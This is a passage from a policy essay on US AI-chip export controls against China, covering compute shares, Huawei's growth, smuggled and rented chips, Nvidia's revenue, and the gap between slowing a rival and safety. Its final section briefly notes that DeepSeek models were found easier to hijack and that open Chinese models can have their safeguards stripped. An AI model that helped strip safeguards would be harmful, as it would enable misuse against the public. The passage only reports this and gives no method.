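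National totals are also a poor guide to the compute available for a single model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs. At 40 percent utilization, the Horinger site could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. China has enough chips for some very large training runs if it concentrates them, although that would leave fewer for everyone else.

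Chinese models are closer to US models than the chip controls alone would suggest, partly because of distillation and efficient engineering, such as DeepSeek's with the H800. The lag estimates cannot separate the effects of the two. Some companies also bought chips early. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had spent roughly $180 million on two data centers, and that only four other Chinese companies then had as many chips. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers also legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the October 2023 revision.

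Smuggled and rented chips make up more than half of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data between China and other countries. This seems wrong, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one site. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia 'no longer' shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* describes Chinese companies using data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for training. BIS did not clearly restrict such rentals until November 2026, so the model comparisons from July tested controls that still had a very large gap.

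A government can tell from the lag how soon a rival will have a model as good as today's best. Compute determines how many people can use that model, how many copies can work at once and how many experiments developers can run to improve the next one. If both countries had the same model, Epoch's compute shares of 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China would let the United States run about seven copies for every one in China.

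### Delay or substitution

Defenders of the controls mostly argue that they limit how widely China can deploy AI and that their effects grow over time. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, quotes Lennart Heim's view that a compute advantage "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's shortage will get worse as its demand grows. It estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

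CFR probably overstates Huawei's weakness when it says that even a hundredfold increase in output by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's. By Epoch's figures, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. CFR is still right that Huawei is far behind, because nobody expects it to grow nearly that fast.

Defenders can always say the controls need another year, which makes their argument hard to disprove, but the memory stockpile provides a way to test it. If Epoch is right, Huawei's output should stall or fall in 2027, unless smugglers bring in much more HBM. If output keeps rising quickly on Chinese memory, the defenders' case will be much weaker.

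Jensen Huang, the most prominent critic of the controls, said in December 2025 that they had not slowed China and that Chinese buyers would not accept degraded chips (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*). Senator John Kennedy replied that Huang was not an objective source. He isn't, but the H20's sales that autumn showed that he was right about the degraded chips.

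There is good evidence that Chinese chips are replacing American ones in China. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, measured by rated speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes how quickly Huawei's AI chip business is growing. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports plans for a one-gigawatt site. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, the site would need nearly half a million H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei makes in a year. Epoch thinks Chinese developers forced to use Huawei's chips could help the company find and fix faults in its software, as American developers did for Nvidia.

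The think tank IFP replies that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sold. Beijing's refusal in 2026 to admit the 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong supports this. But Washington had by then spent four years cutting off Chinese companies, sometimes with no notice, so the refusal is poor evidence of what Beijing would have done without the controls.

The controls have so far cost American companies less than critics feared. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion with almost no revenue from China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its chips. But once Nvidia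 can make more chips than those customers want, losing China will reduce its sales.

The controls have probably left China with substantially less AI compute than it would otherwise have had and delayed its models somewhat. They have also given Huawei customers it could not have won on quality. Their effect on the Chinese military, the stated target of the October 2022 rule, is unknown. A national shortage may hardly have affected a military laboratory that needs only a few dozen chips, like the buyers C4ADS found.

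### Slower is different from safer

The controls tested whether a government can make chips scarce for a rival. A safety rule for domestic developers works only if its compute threshold picks out the models that could do serious harm and developers above the threshold then take steps that make that harm less likely. Neither Huawei's output nor the lag of Chinese models is evidence of whether such a rule would work. A company short of chips can still release an unsafe model. In September 2025, after nearly three years of controls, the US government found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones.

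One indirect argument for the controls is that slowing China gives American developers time to test their models properly. The controls don't require anyone to use the time that way, and American companies still compete with each other whatever happens to China. The British tests suggest that if an American developer carefully blocks its model from helping with cyberattacks, anyone may be able to download a similarly capable Chinese model four to seven months later and remove its safeguards. A domestic rule can still reduce accidents at the company it covers, but its protection against misuse may be brief unless other countries adopt similar rules.

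Chip scarcity can also weaken legal compute thresholds. DeepSeek published its methods for saving compute, and American developers can use them to stay below the thresholds.

Better evidence would have to come from the domestic laws. California's law has applied since January 2026, and researchers could compare how developers test models, handle incidents and delay risky releases before and after the law covered them. Even this comparison would be difficult, because only a few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the largest had promised to test their models before any law required them to report on the testing.
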